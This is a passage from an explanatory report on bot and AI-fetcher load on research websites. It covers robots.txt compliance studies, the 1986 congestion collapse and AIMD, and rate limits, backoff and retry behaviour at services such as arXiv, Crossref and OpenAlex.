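| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section allowed | Nothing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
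| Crawlers for search-engine optimisation (SEO) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Headless browsers (run by a program, without a screen) | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Average, including types not shown | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. Their averages support this, but many bots left 30 seconds between requests even when not asked to, and an address that sent only one request counted as fully compliant. Kim and colleagues also compared individual bots with their own behaviour under the usual robots.txt file. Only six slowed down by a statistically significant amount when the file asked for a crawl delay, and two of those six names belong to programming libraries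 that many unrelated scripts use. Twelve became significantly more compliant when the file banned crawling altogether. A ban therefore seems to have changed the behaviour of more bots than a request to slow down did, which is a problem for hosts that want to stay open to crawlers.

The crawl-delay scores have another weakness, because Kim and colleagues measured the gaps between requests separately for each IP address. A harvester that used 200 addresses, like the one Lyrasis described, could send nearly seven requests a second and still get a perfect score.

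I'd also be wary of the low score for search engines.

Kim and colleagues list five search crawlers individually, and four of them scored above 0.9 when the site closed. The average for search crawlers as a whole probably includes some, such as Googlebot, that had permission to fetch pages and so could hardly score well.

AI companies' bots varied widely in compliance, and an operator's promise to respect robots.txt helps predict what its bot will do, but not reliably. When the site closed to bots, Amazon's Amazonbot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot and ChatGPT-User all scored 1.0. The table's row for AI assistants is identical to ChatGPT-User's scores, so it seems to rest on that one bot. ByteDance makes no promise to respect robots.txt, and its Bytespider scored 0.03. Apple does promise to respect it, but its Applebot scored 0.04 and made more than 15% of all visits to the 36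 sites.

Nine of 34 bots did not request robots.txt during the crawl-delay test, and 15 of 47 did not request it in each of the stricter tests. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers read the file at least once in every week, although this measure apparently also counts against bots that did not visit for a week.

Bots can also use false names, and one that calls itself Googlebot can get the access a site gives Googlebot. Kim and colleagues looked for bot names that came from one network at least 90% of the time and occasionally from others, and found 18. Only 33 of 9,103 requests under the name Googlebot were suspicious, and 381 of 15,132 under Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu. Most of the suspected networks for Baiduspider belong to Chinese telecoms companies, which Baidu may well use itself. But the university's filters had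 probably removed some impostors before their requests reached the logs.

Bots that give no recognisable name are probably a bigger gap. Known bots made only 317,532 of the 761,956 visits in the logs. The rest came from people and unidentified programs, and nobody can score a visitor's compliance without knowing that it is a program. Headless browsers, which scored close to zero on two of the three files, may be the best hint of how the unidentified programs behave.

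Hosts have nevertheless kept adding rules. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) found that the share of reputable news sites closed to at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. When these sites named an AI crawler in robots.txt, they shut it out completely 98% of the time. A complete block may suit a newspaper that sells its articles, but a repository that wants people to find its papers needs more selective rules.

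AI companies give their bots different names for different jobs, so hosts can set separate rules for each. Besides GPTBot and ChatGPT-User, OpenAI has OAI-SearchBot for its search index. Anthropic uses ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' requests. Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures visibility in AI answers, could determine the rules on 569 of the start-up sites they studied. Only 15 disallowed a training crawler while allowing the AI search crawlers. Start-ups want publicity, however, so libraries may well choose differently.

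### Fetches that a person sets off

*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that fetches prompted by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites. To test how the services behind these fetches treat a website, Chen and colleagues set up two sites and, between mid-September and early November 2026, asked AI services about pages on them. They reached OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI through the interfaces these companies sell to programmers, tested Google separately, and also tried the consumer apps of ten services.

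Each address contained a tag for the service that would receive it, so the researchers could recognise a fetcher whatever name it used. Each page contained codes that a model could not guess. When an answer quoted the right code, a new request in the server's log showed that the service had just fetched the page. If there was no new request, the service had used a stored copy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
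|---|---|---|---|
| Stated policy for user-triggered fetches | robots.txt rules "may not apply" | Respects robots.txt | Documentation doesn't say |
| Name the fetcher sends | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser's |
| Requests for robots.txt | None | Before nearly all page requests | None that the researchers could identify |
| Page requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after an error asking for a ten-second wait | 3–4 | 1 | 5–7, overlapping |
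| Time before a changed page reached answers | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more |

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their evidence is that they saw no sign of either company's fetcher reading it. The files on the test sites allowed everything, so no fetcher could violate them, and the test can't show whether Claude-User would have stayed away from a closed page. Claude-User did reread the file after 60 to 70 minutes, well within the standard's 24-hour limit.

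OpenAI's policy seems to have changed. Kim and colleagues had recorded a promise that ChatGPT-User would respect robots.txt, and it did so in early 2025 when their test site closed to crawlers. Of the ten consumer apps in the later study, only one clearly requested robots.txt before its first page. Five did not, two were unclear, and two never fetched a page.

The companies also differ in how their fetchers handle server errors. A server can attach a "Retry-After" line to an error, with the time the client should wait before retrying. None of the three fetchers waited the requested ten seconds and then retried. OpenAI's retried too early after a "service unavailable" error, but gave up at once after "too many requests". Anthropic's gave up, which is even better for the host than waiting. xAI's sent several overlapping requests whatever the server replied, and made between 57 and 77 requests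 when the researchers gave it an endless chain of redirects.

A host would also struggle to find xAI's fetcher in its logs. Its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. In a sample of 100 requests, 62 came from internet or phone providers. Chen and colleagues could not tell whether these were home connections, since many such companies also sell hosting. Unlike a real browser, the fetcher did not run the scripts on a page, so the check Wikimedia used to estimate its bot traffic might still detect it.

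All three companies spare hosts some work by reusing a page fetched for one customer to answer another customer's question. A thousand questions about the same paper within half an hour might therefore require only one fetch from arXiv. The companies largely disregard the site's instructions about how long a copy may be kept. Because of this reuse, a correction or retraction notice might take a day or more to reach answers.

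These results come from two new websites, and companies may treat an established one differently. Companies can also change their behaviour overnight. In mid-October, Anthropic's fetcher began to obey one of the caching instructions it had ignored. The test questions also supplied the page's address. When a service has to find its own sources, one question can set off 10 to 40 fetches, according to an audit by Sayyid-Ali and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite.

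### A browser or a crawler?

OpenAI justifies its policy by saying that a person starts the fetch. This distinction is almost as old as the web. *The Web Robots FAQ* says browsers are not robots because a human operates them and they don't automatically retrieve the documents a page refers to, apart from images. When someone gives ChatGPT the address of a paper and asks for a summary, the fetch fits this description of a browser quite well. The person chose the page and might otherwise have opened it in a browser, which would also have loaded the scripts that AI fetchers don't load.

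When a user triggers a fetch, a robots.txt ban would mostly hurt that user. Some people use AI tools because ordinary websites are hard for them to use, and a host that wrote "Disallow: /" to stop bulk copying may not have meant to block them. RFC 9309 doesn't settle whether the ban applies, because it defines crawlers as automated clients, gives search engines as its example, and has no rule for fetches that a user triggers.

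One argument for calling the fetcher a crawler comes from the same FAQ, which says a program that follows links is still a robot even if it uses "some heuristic" to select pages and spreads its requests over a long time. When someone asks an assistant for the evidence on a drug, the model rather than the user chooses the pages, and it may open dozens. Chen and colleagues add that the page goes to software instead of to the user, which arguably brings the fetch under robots.txt. The service may then keep the page to answer other people, which a browser doesn't do. The host also gets little in return. In a Pew Research Center study that Chen and colleagues cite, Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time.

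For limiting load, who picked the pages matters more than who asked the question. A host writes "Disallow: /search" because the addresses under that path are nearly endless and take a lot of computing to serve, and the load is the same when a model requests them to answer a person's question. A sensible rule would let a fetcher open any address that a person supplied, but require it to follow robots.txt for every page that the model picks. An agent that spends hours choosing and reading pages in response to a single prompt would then count as a crawler.

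Only the operator could apply this rule, since the host never sees the user's message. Anthropic's stated policy goes further, and suggests that a commercial service can obey robots.txt even for pages that users request. But if its fetcher skips pages the file closes, its customers miss answers that a competitor's customers get. They may notice that loss, whereas a search engine that obeyed the file in 1994 gave up little of value.

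### Newer preference files

Several groups are developing files that can express more than robots.txt, but most cover what a company may do with a page after fetching it. The IETF's work on AI preferences (AIPref) would let a publisher state whether others may use its material for purposes such as training a model. Cloudflare's Content Signals policy adds a line to robots.txt that states preferences for search, AI input and AI training. Mehri and colleagues found such a line on 26 of the 569 sites they studied.

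Neither of these limits load. A company that fetches pages only for training would have no reason to visit a site that forbids training, so a preference about use might save the host some requests. But a company allowed to use the same pages for search can still fetch all of them as fast as it likes.

Another proposal, llms.txt, gives language models a short guide to a site, with links to simple text versions of its main pages. It could reduce load by shortening an agent's search. However, the proposal uses Markdown for those pages, and in the tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown files and then rejected them, so the host served files that went unused.

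Marro and colleagues propose a file, agent-permissions.json, that does let a host limit load. Each rule names an action, such as following a link or submitting a form, and the part of the page where the rule applies. The host can add a maximum rate, a cap on simultaneous actions, permitted hours, or a requirement that a person confirm the action. In one of their examples, an agent may click the "Post" button at most ten times an hour. The file can also point agents to an interface made for programs, which they should use instead of the web pages when possible. Koster considered a speed limit and visiting hours thirty years earlier, but agent-permissions.json lets the host set a different limit for a search form that takes a lot of computing than for an ordinary link.

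Marro and colleagues have written a software library that reads the file. They describe how the program that controls an agent's browser could check each action against the file and block those that break a rule, so enforcing these limits would not depend on the model itself. They hope that the makers of popular agent software will turn this check on by default, so that ignoring the file takes deliberate effort. They name research repositories among the sites that would benefit, but they report no figures on adoption, and an operator can still leave the check out.

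Even if every operator cooperated, a limit on each agent would not limit the total load. Ten thousand agents that each submit ten searches an hour send 100,000 an hour, or about 28 a second. A host could set the limit lower, but it would have to guess how many agents will come.

Chen and colleagues suggest helping busy servers in a different way, by labelling each request as essential to an answer or merely exploratory. An overloaded host could then serve the essential requests first and slow down the rest. This would work only if operators labelled their requests honestly, but each operator would get faster service by labelling everything essential.

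## How did congestion control stop the internet from collapsing?

In the 1980s, the internet's links had the same problem as a host that can't predict how many clients will come. Engineers solved it with *congestion control*, rules that make senders slow down when a shared link is overloaded. Each sender sets its speed based on what happens to its own data, so nobody has to count the senders or assign them rates.

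### The collapse of 1986

Computers on the internet split data into packets, which routers pass from link to link. When packets arrive faster than the next link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue, and when the queue is full, it discards any more that arrive. Most senders recover from these losses using TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol. The receiver acknowledges the data it gets, and the sender resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives in time.

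In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Sending a 2,000-character page had taken half a second and now took nearly seven minutes. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, called this the first of a series of "congestion collapses", a term coined by the engineer John Nagle. Floyd (2000), in *Congestion Control Principles*, defines a collapse as a state in which adding load reduces the useful work the network does.

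The network was still busy in 1986, but mostly with copies of packets that had already been sent. TCP's specification suggested that a sender keep a running average of how long acknowledgements took, and resend a packet if none arrived within twice that time. But delay in a queue rises steeply as a link fills up, as it does on a busy server. Jacobson, who worked at the laboratory, found that twice the average was long enough only up to about 30% load. Beyond that, an increase in load made senders retransmit packets that were still waiting in a queue. The copies made the queue longer, which delayed more packets and led to more copies. He called it "the network equivalent of pouring gasoline on a fire". It could go on indefinitely, since the copies kept the links full.

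New connections worsened the congestion by sending a burst of packets as soon as they opened. In a test between two workstations, one connection used only 35% of its available bandwidth and wasted the rest on retransmissions, sending some of the data five times. In a revised version of the paper, Jacobson and Karels (1988) reported that routers commonly dropped 10% of incoming packets, and they put much of the blame on how programmers had implemented TCP rather than on the protocol itself.

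### Probe gently, cut sharply

The repairs followed from a principle Jacobson called conservation of packets. A connection running at full speed should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. An acknowledgement signals to the sender that a packet has left. The sender also keeps a *window*, the maximum number of packets it may have in transit at once. Its speed is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time.

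Jacobson and Karels changed the timer to allow for variation in the round-trip time as well as its average, and made it wait longer after each failed attempt. They also had new connections start with a single packet and double the window every round trip, a procedure called slow start. When they repeated the workstation test with the new code, the connection wasted nothing on retransmissions and delivered 16 kilobytes a second instead of 7.

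A sender also needed a way to tell that a link was overloaded. On most paths, damage in transit destroyed fewer than 1% of packets, so a missing packet usually meant that a queue had overflowed. Routers already dropped packets when their queues were full, so senders could treat a loss as a sign of overload without any change to the routers.

The rule for responding to this sign is *additive increase, multiplicative decrease*, or AIMD. If W is the window, then after each round trip

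- without a loss, W becomes W + a;
- with a loss, W becomes b × W, where b is between 0 and 1.

Jacobson and Karels set the increase, a, to 1 packet and the cut, b, to ½. Jacobson modelled the queue in each interval as N new packets plus a multiple γ of the previous queue, Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁. When leftover packets cause so many retransmissions that γ exceeds 1, the queue grows exponentially. Senders have to shrink their traffic at least as fast, so each cut has to be a fraction of their current traffic. The increase should be small because a network fills up easily but takes a long time to clear.

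They tried the rule on four pairs of machines that shared one link, with settings chosen to cause congestion. Under the old code, 4,000 of 11,000 packets were retransmissions. The link could carry about 25 kilobytes a second, but the four transfers got 8, 5, 5 and 0.5. The remaining quarter of the capacity was wasted. Under the new code, only 89 of 8,281 packets were retransmissions, and the transfers got 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5. The shares were still unequal because two of the receivers ran older software that delayed acknowledgements, so their senders transmitted in bursts and lost more packets.

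### Why the shares even out

AIMD also moves senders towards equal shares, even if they know nothing about each other. For example, two senders might share a link with a capacity of 100, starting at rates of 80 and 20. Each halves its rate whenever the total reaches 100 and otherwise adds 1 at every step.

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Gap | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.74 |
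| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.74 |
| Link full again, 25 steps later | 65 | 35 | 30 | 0.92 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 | 0.92 |
| Link full again, 25 steps later | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 | 0.98 |

The first cut reduces A's rate by 40 and B's by 10, and then both gain 25. Each halving therefore halves the gap between them, and the equal increases leave it unchanged. If the senders subtracted a fixed 10 instead of halving, A would alternate between 80 and 70 and B between 20 and 10, so the gap would stay at 60. If they multiplied their rates to raise them as well as to lower them, A would always have four times as much as B.

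The index in the last column comes from Chiu and Jain (1989), in *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*. For n senders with rates x₁ to xₙ, it is

F = (Σxᵢ)² / (n Σxᵢ²).

The fairness index equals 1 when all n senders have the same rate and 1/n when one sender has everything. Chiu and Jain studied senders that know only their own rate and whether the link is overloaded, and considered every rule that sets the new rate to a constant plus a multiple of the old one. They proved that senders can be sure of reaching both full use and equal shares only if they decrease their rates by multiplying them by a fraction, with nothing added, and include a fixed step when they increase them. Shares even out fastest when the increase is only the fixed step.

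Chiu and Jain's proof assumes a single bottleneck and senders that all cooperate. It also assumes that every sender gets the same signal at the same time and reacts before the next one. On a real link, one sender may lose a packet while another doesn't, and they warn that they can't guarantee convergence when some senders get the signal much later than others.

Distance matters too. TCP adds a packet per round trip, so a connection to a nearby server speeds up more often than one to a distant server. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, derived the effect from the AIMD rule. If a connection loses a packet each time its window reaches W, the window climbs from W/2 back to W over W/2 round trips and averages 3W/4. The connection therefore sends about 3W²/8 packets for each one it loses, which makes the loss rate p = 8/(3W²). With packets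 of B bytes and a round-trip time of R seconds, the highest average rate is

1.22 × B / (R√p) bytes a second.

That is about 300 kilobytes a second for 1,460-byte packets, a 60-millisecond round trip and a 1% loss rate. A connection with half the round-trip time would get twice as much, so TCP gives equal shares only to connections in similar circumstances.

### Why senders complied

Most computers halved their rate because their operating system did it for them, though nothing in the network forced them to. *The Evolution of Internet Congestion* (Bauer, Clark and Lehr, 2009) explains that the operating systems of the sender and the receiver run TCP's congestion control, so application developers don't have to think about it. Jacobson and Karels put their changes into Berkeley's version of Unix. The Sun workstations in their tests already ran Berkeley's TCP code, so an improvement in one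 place could spread to many machines. The internet was also small, with about 10,000 users in 1986, according to ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet*.

Some of the changes immediately helped whoever installed them. The workstation with slow start more than doubled its own speed, whatever other senders did. Halving the rate after a loss is different, because a sender that refuses to halve can take the capacity that others give up. A general collapse would hurt everyone, but one such sender hardly makes it more likely. Fear of collapse is therefore a good reason to want a rule but gives any one sender little reason to obey it. Floyd considered the risk from a few cheating connections limited and worried about large numbers of them.

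Professional norms and standards partly made up for the lack of individual incentives to use congestion control. Floyd and Fall saw "no concrete incentives" for individual users to comply, but thought that engineers' shared belief in congestion control discouraged software vendors from releasing products without it. The IETF published Floyd's RFC 2914 as a statement of best current practice. It warns of an "arms race" in which vendors advertise a "faster TCP" and competitors follow until nobody slows down for congestion any more. It also repeats an earlier IETF warning that designers of more aggressive protocols would have to show that their protocols don't threaten the network's stability.

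The IETF had no way to punish anyone who ignored its congestion control standards. But relatively few organisations wrote operating systems, and their engineers mostly wanted to follow the standards. I think the operating systems' defaults deserve most of the credit, because they let a small number of engineers decide how nearly every computer handled congestion.

### Programs that take more than their share

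A program can follow TCP's rules on every connection and still get more than its share by opening several. If it splits a download over ten connections, a loss on one cuts its total rate by 5% instead of 50%, and it then adds ten packets per round trip instead of one. A program with nine connections gets about 90% of the capacity of a link it shares with one person using a single connection. Floyd notes that under the web standard at the time, browsers were supposed to keep no more than two connections open to any server.

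*TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) analyses what happens when users who care only about their own speed each open as many connections as they can. The link stays full, but a growing share of packets is lost. If the loss rate is p, senders transmit 1/(1 − p) packets for each one that gets through, or two when half are lost, and this waste grows without limit as connections are added. The waste is limited if sending also burdens the user, or if users take account of the burden on others. The paper suggests that these limits may partly explain why download programs with many connections hadn't caused a collapse.

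*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet*, by Akella, Seshan and colleagues, examines what happens when each sender changes its congestion control to get the highest speed for itself. The network still ran reasonably efficiently with an older version of TCP and simple router queues, but it became very inefficient with newer versions of TCP. The older version probably recovered so badly from a run of losses that senders didn't benefit from being greedy. If so, the early internet may have depended less on its users' goodwill than engineers believed.

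Other programs, including some video applications, bypass TCP and don't slow down unless their designers add congestion control. Floyd reports a simulation in which three TCP connections shared a link with one sender that ignored losses. That sender's packets then had to cross a second link with only 9% of the first one's capacity. As the sender raised its rate from under 1% to 131% of the shared link's capacity, useful traffic fell from 99% to 11%. The extra packets crowded out TCP traffic on the shared link and were then dropped before the second link, so the sender gained nothing from them.

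### Enforcement at the routers

Jacobson pointed out in 1988 that senders can prevent overload but can't ensure fair shares, because only routers see all the traffic that meets at a link. One solution is *fair queueing*, in which a router keeps a separate queue for each connection and serves the queues in turn. A sender that transmits too much then mostly delays its own traffic. In *Making Greed Work in Networks*, Shenker found that when users are selfish, the outcome depends crucially on how routers choose whom to serve. Legout and Biersack's *Beyond TCP-Friendliness* (1999) proposed a network of fair schedulers that would not rely on cooperation between users.

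Floyd and Fall tested this kind of scheduling in simulations. When one unresponsive sender competed with three TCP connections, the router held it to about a quarter of the link and little capacity was wasted. With three unresponsive senders and one TCP connection, useful traffic filled only 35% of capacity, compared with 10% without fair scheduling. A very large number of small unresponsive senders could cause a collapse with or without fair scheduling, because each would stay within its share while most of its packets were never delivered.

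Floyd and Fall argued that routers should instead look for heavy senders that fail to slow down, and restrict them while the link is congested. In one of their suggested tests, a sender fails if its losses more than quadruple but its rate stays at 90% or more of what it was. By the formula above, a TCP connection would have halved its rate. The restrictions were meant to take away the reward for cheating. Floyd and Fall said the tests could catch a few offenders in a mostly compliant network, but could not replace compliance.

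The agreement has since weakened. *Principles for Internet Congestion Management* (Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2024) reports that major companies no longer follow the rule that a connection should take no more bandwidth than standard TCP would. Google, Amazon, Akamai, Dropbox and Spotify use BBR, a more aggressive method, for much of their traffic. BBR still reacts to congestion. Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* lists it among the methods that treat rising delay as a warning before packets are lost. The internet has kept working, which fits Floyd's view that preventing collapse requires less of senders than fairness does. To prevent collapse, they only have to avoid transmitting fast while most of their packets are being lost.

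Brown and colleagues also question whether every connection should get an equal share of capacity, since people pay for internet access, not for connections. They propose that routers divide congested links according to customers' access agreements. Internet providers had already moved partly in this direction by 2009, when Bauer and colleagues described limits on how much data a customer could send in a day or month.

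### What carries over to web services

A web server can suffer a spiral much like the one in 1986. The slides *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet* compare needless retransmissions with users who press "Reload" when a page is slow. Software that repeats a failed request has the same effect, as the University of North Carolina's library found when slow searches led to repeated ones. Floyd and Fall describe another kind of collapse, in which links are busy with data that nobody wants any more. The same can happen to a database if it keeps computing answers for clients that have given up. If a client repeats a 60-second query after 30 seconds and the server doesn't cancel the first one, the server has two copies to work on.

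Jacobson also sketched a version of AIMD for clients that send separate requests instead of a continuous stream. After a sign of overload, the client doubles the time between requests. When conditions improve, it should add a fixed amount to its request rate. Taking a fixed amount off the wait would instead raise the rate by larger and larger steps. Cutting the wait from ten seconds to nine raises the rate by 11%, but cutting it from two seconds to one doubles it. Jacobson reported that adding a fixed amount to the rate worked well in simulations.

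TCP carries almost every web request, but it protects the network, not the server's processor. A difficult database query may be only a few hundred bytes long, and the server's operating system acknowledges it before the database starts work on it. No packet is lost, so TCP doesn't slow the client down, even if the query takes a minute to answer. The host has to signal the overload separately, for example by sending an error message to ask the client to wait. Even then, a client that halves its number of requests may barely reduce the load, because requests differ far more in the work they require than packets do, nearly all of which are 1,500 bytes or smaller.

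Fairness between connections also does little to help a library serve its readers. Bauer and colleagues note that TCP controls each connection separately and sets no limit on a computer's total traffic. Under fair queueing by IP address, a harvester with 200 addresses would get 80% of the service when competing with 50 readers who had one address each. To give people or organisations equal shares, the host would have to know which addresses belonged to each of them.

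Web clients also have less reason to comply. A sender that helped bring down the early internet lost its own connection, but a crawler that brings down one library catalogue can move on to the next. Most of the world's TCP code is in a few operating systems, whereas the developer of each application usually decides whether it repeats a web request or gives up.

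## How do research services limit how fast a client may ask?

Research services set rate limits, which cap how many requests one client may make in a given time, because TCP doesn't protect a web server's processor from overload. The limits usually apply to a service's *API* (application programming interface), which handles requests from programs. A rate limit reduces load only if the server can refuse excess requests with little processing and the refused clients wait before trying again.

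### The token bucket

Many servers count requests with a *token bucket*. The server keeps an imaginary bucket for each client, adds tokens at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and removes one for every request. If the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request.

Suppose a bucket holds 20 tokens and gains two a second. A client that has been quiet for a while can send 20 requests at once. If it sends five a second instead, the bucket loses a net three tokens a second and is empty after about seven seconds. From then on, the server accepts two of every five requests. The server accepts at most 20 + 2t requests from the client in t seconds, or 140 in the first minute.

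A counter that resets every minute is simpler but allows larger bursts. With a cap of 120 requests a minute, a client can send 120 in the last second of one minute and 120 more in the first second of the next. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, uses both methods, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *What layers of the MediaWiki traffic stack involve rate limiting?*. Its general limiter is a *leaky bucket*, which fills with each request, drains steadily, and has much the same effect as a token bucket. It limits login attempts with a counter that expires.

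If every request uses one token, a simple lookup counts as much as a search that takes far more computing. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, therefore gives each client a daily budget in dollars and deducts a price that depends on the type of request. In July 2026, OpenAlex's *Authentication & Pricing* listed single-record lookups as free, filtered lists at 10 cents per thousand and keyword searches at a dollar per thousand. A free account got a budget of one dollar a day.

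OpenAlex's daily budget refills at midnight, so a client could use it all at once. A free account, currently limited to 30 requests a second, can use a dollar's worth of searches at July's prices in 33 seconds. OpenAlex now makes new accounts spread their first dollar over about 50 minutes, according to its *Authentication* documentation.

Some hosts also limit how many requests a client may have running at the same time. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of scholarly papers, allows one for anonymous users and three for those who give an email address. Much like TCP's window, this limit makes the client slow down when the server does. If each query takes six seconds, a client that may run three at once can complete at most 30 a minute, even if its rate limit would allow more. If each query takes a minute, it can complete only three a minute.

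### Refusals and waiting times

A service can turn down a request with either of two status codes in HTTP, the protocol for web requests. Code 429, "Too Many Requests", normally means that the client has gone over its limit. Code 503, "Service Unavailable", means that the server can't handle the request at the moment, whoever sent it. Either reply can include a `Retry-After` header, which gives the wait in seconds or as a date. Wikimedia usually includes this header with both codes, and asks clients that don't get one to wait at least five seconds or to wait longer after each failure.

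arXiv has used the codes differently. A mathematician who looked up two or three papers a day got a 429 with the message "Rate exceeded" in November 2025. Idrissi (2025), in *Rate exceeded?*, asked whether this was a bug. arXiv replied that his usage was fine and that the message reflected the server's capacity and the total number of users. Excessive use by one client would have produced a 503. A program that followed the usual meanings would have drawn the wrong conclusion from either code.

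A host can also report to clients how much of their allowance is left, so they can slow down before they hit the limit. An IETF draft proposes two standard headers for this. `RateLimit-Policy` describes the rule, such as 100 requests per 60 seconds, and `RateLimit` gives the number of requests the client has left and the time until the reset, such as 20 requests and 15 seconds. A client could then spread those 20 requests over the 15 seconds.

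For now, Crossref and OpenAlex use rate-limit headers with similar names but different meanings. Crossref's `x-rate-limit-limit` is a number of requests per interval, while OpenAlex's `X-RateLimit-Limit` is the budget for the whole day, so a developer writing an agent's search tool has to handle each service separately.

Precise waiting times can also cause many clients to return at once. OpenAlex resets every budget at midnight UTC and reports how many seconds remain until the reset. Programs that have run out of budget may therefore all resume at midnight. The same thing can happen when a server refuses hundreds of clients within a second and gives them all the same `Retry-After` time.

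### Backoff and jitter

A client that doesn't know how long to wait can use *exponential backoff*, which doubles the wait after each failure. Before retry number n, the wait is

w = min(M, b × 2ⁿ⁻¹),

where b is the first wait and M is the longest one allowed. With b = 1 second and M = 64 seconds, the client waits 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and then 64 seconds each time. *Jitter* makes the wait random. In a common version, the client picks a time anywhere between zero and w.

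Suppose a brief fault makes 1,000 clients fail at once. The server recovers immediately, but it can accept only 100 requests per second and refuses the rest. Without jitter, all 1,000 clients retry after one second, and 900 fail. Those 900 retry together two seconds later, and 800 fail. The server is idle between these bursts, and the gaps grow until they reach the 64-second maximum. The last 100 clients succeed on the tenth retry, after 5 minutes and 19 seconds and a total of 5,500 retries. Without the 64-second maximum, it would take 17 minutes.

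With jitter, the first second is just as bad because all the first retries fall within it, but later retries spread out. A calculation with average numbers, in half-second steps, gives roughly 3,100 requests in total. More than 95% of the clients get an answer within 15 seconds, and the last few in under a minute. The server runs at full capacity for the first six or seven seconds, so little of its time is wasted.

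A longer first wait would work even better here. If each client retried at a random time within 20 seconds, about 50 would arrive each second and almost all would succeed on the first retry. When a server sends a `Retry-After` time, clients can treat it as a minimum and add a random delay.

In a log from January 2026, a Wikipedia bot backed off after a refusal by doubling its wait from five seconds to ten and halving the number of results it requested, from 2,500 to 1,250. The refusals happened because the bot's user-agent string lacked the email or web address that Wikimedia requires, as a reply on Wikimedia Phabricator (2026) pointed out. Waiting couldn't fix that, but adding an address should have raised the bot's limit.

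### When several layers retry

An AI agent's search passes through several layers of software, and each may repeat a failed request. A web library might make up to three attempts, the search tool might call the library three times, and the model might call the tool three times. One search can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. In general, k layers that each make up to m attempts can send mᵏ requests.

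The load increases most when the server is least able to handle it. If a share f of requests fails, each independently of the others, the average number of requests per search in this example is

(1 − f²⁷) / (1 − f).

With retries, each call leads to an average of two requests when half of all requests fail, 9.4 when 90% fail, and 27 when all fail. As with TCP's retransmissions in 1986, the extra requests can keep a server overloaded after the original fault is gone.

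The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the error along. This is harder with an agent because the model is one of the layers. Even if a developer turns off retries in the library and the tool, the model may respond to an error by rewording its search. The host can't answer a reworded search from its cache, so it may put more load on the server than an exact repeat would.

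### Limits at five research services

The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which runs PubMed, sets out its rules in *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010), and Crossref publishes its limits in *Access and authentication*. The table compares these with the other services' limits. The OpenAlex budgets date from July 2026 and the Wikimedia figures from March.

| Service | Without a key or contact details | With them | If a client exceeds the limit |
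|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | One request every 3 seconds | No keys yet | 429 or 503; limits expire automatically |
| NCBI | 3 a second | 10 a second with a free key, more on request | Error message, then possibly a block on the IP address |
| Crossref | 5 single records or 1 list a second | 10 single records or 3 lists a second with an email address | 429; in rare cases a manual block, with code 403 |
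| OpenAlex | 10 a second, within $0.10 a day | 30 a second, within $1 a day, with a free key | 429 |
| Wikimedia | 500 an hour | 10,000 an hour for programs that log in, far more for approved bots | 429 |

These limits differ more over a whole day than they appear to in the table. A client running at the maximum allowed rate could send 864,000 requests to NCBI with a key and 240,000 to Wikimedia after logging in, but only 28,800 to arXiv. OpenAlex's dollar would buy 1,000 searches, although lookups of single records would still be free.

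NCBI also asks users to run large jobs at weekends or between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. Eastern time on weekdays. It tries to contact a program's developer before it blocks an IP address, and lifts the block once the developer has registered the program's name and a working email address. The email address must be the developer's, not the user's. It isn't obvious who an agent's developer is, because one company may have built the model, another the search tool, and a biologist may have typed the prompt.

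Crossref kept the same rate limits from 2013 until December 2025. By then, requests had tripled in five years to about a billion a month, and the service had sometimes been unavailable to some users. Crossref wanted stricter limits to smooth out spikes rather than reduce total requests. Its *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* (2025) estimated that they would affect only about 40 users a week, who could still get the same data more slowly.

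Some Crossref users were spreading complex requests over several IP addresses. In July 2026, Crossref announced in *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026) that it would count requests by email address, so extra IP addresses would no longer help. Crossref doesn't check the email addresses, so a client could invent several, though Crossref may block users who repeatedly give invalid ones. Colleagues who share an email address now also share its limit.

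Crossref also advises clients to watch response times and back off when they rise, as some newer versions of congestion control do.

OpenAlex has moved from email addresses to API keys. It was handling 1.5 billion calls a month in January 2026. In *API keys required starting Feb 13 (and some new endpoints!)*, Priem (2026) wrote that the old system "was never secure and couldn't scale" and announced that almost all use would require a key. OpenAlex now allows casual use without a key, but users with one get ten times the budget.

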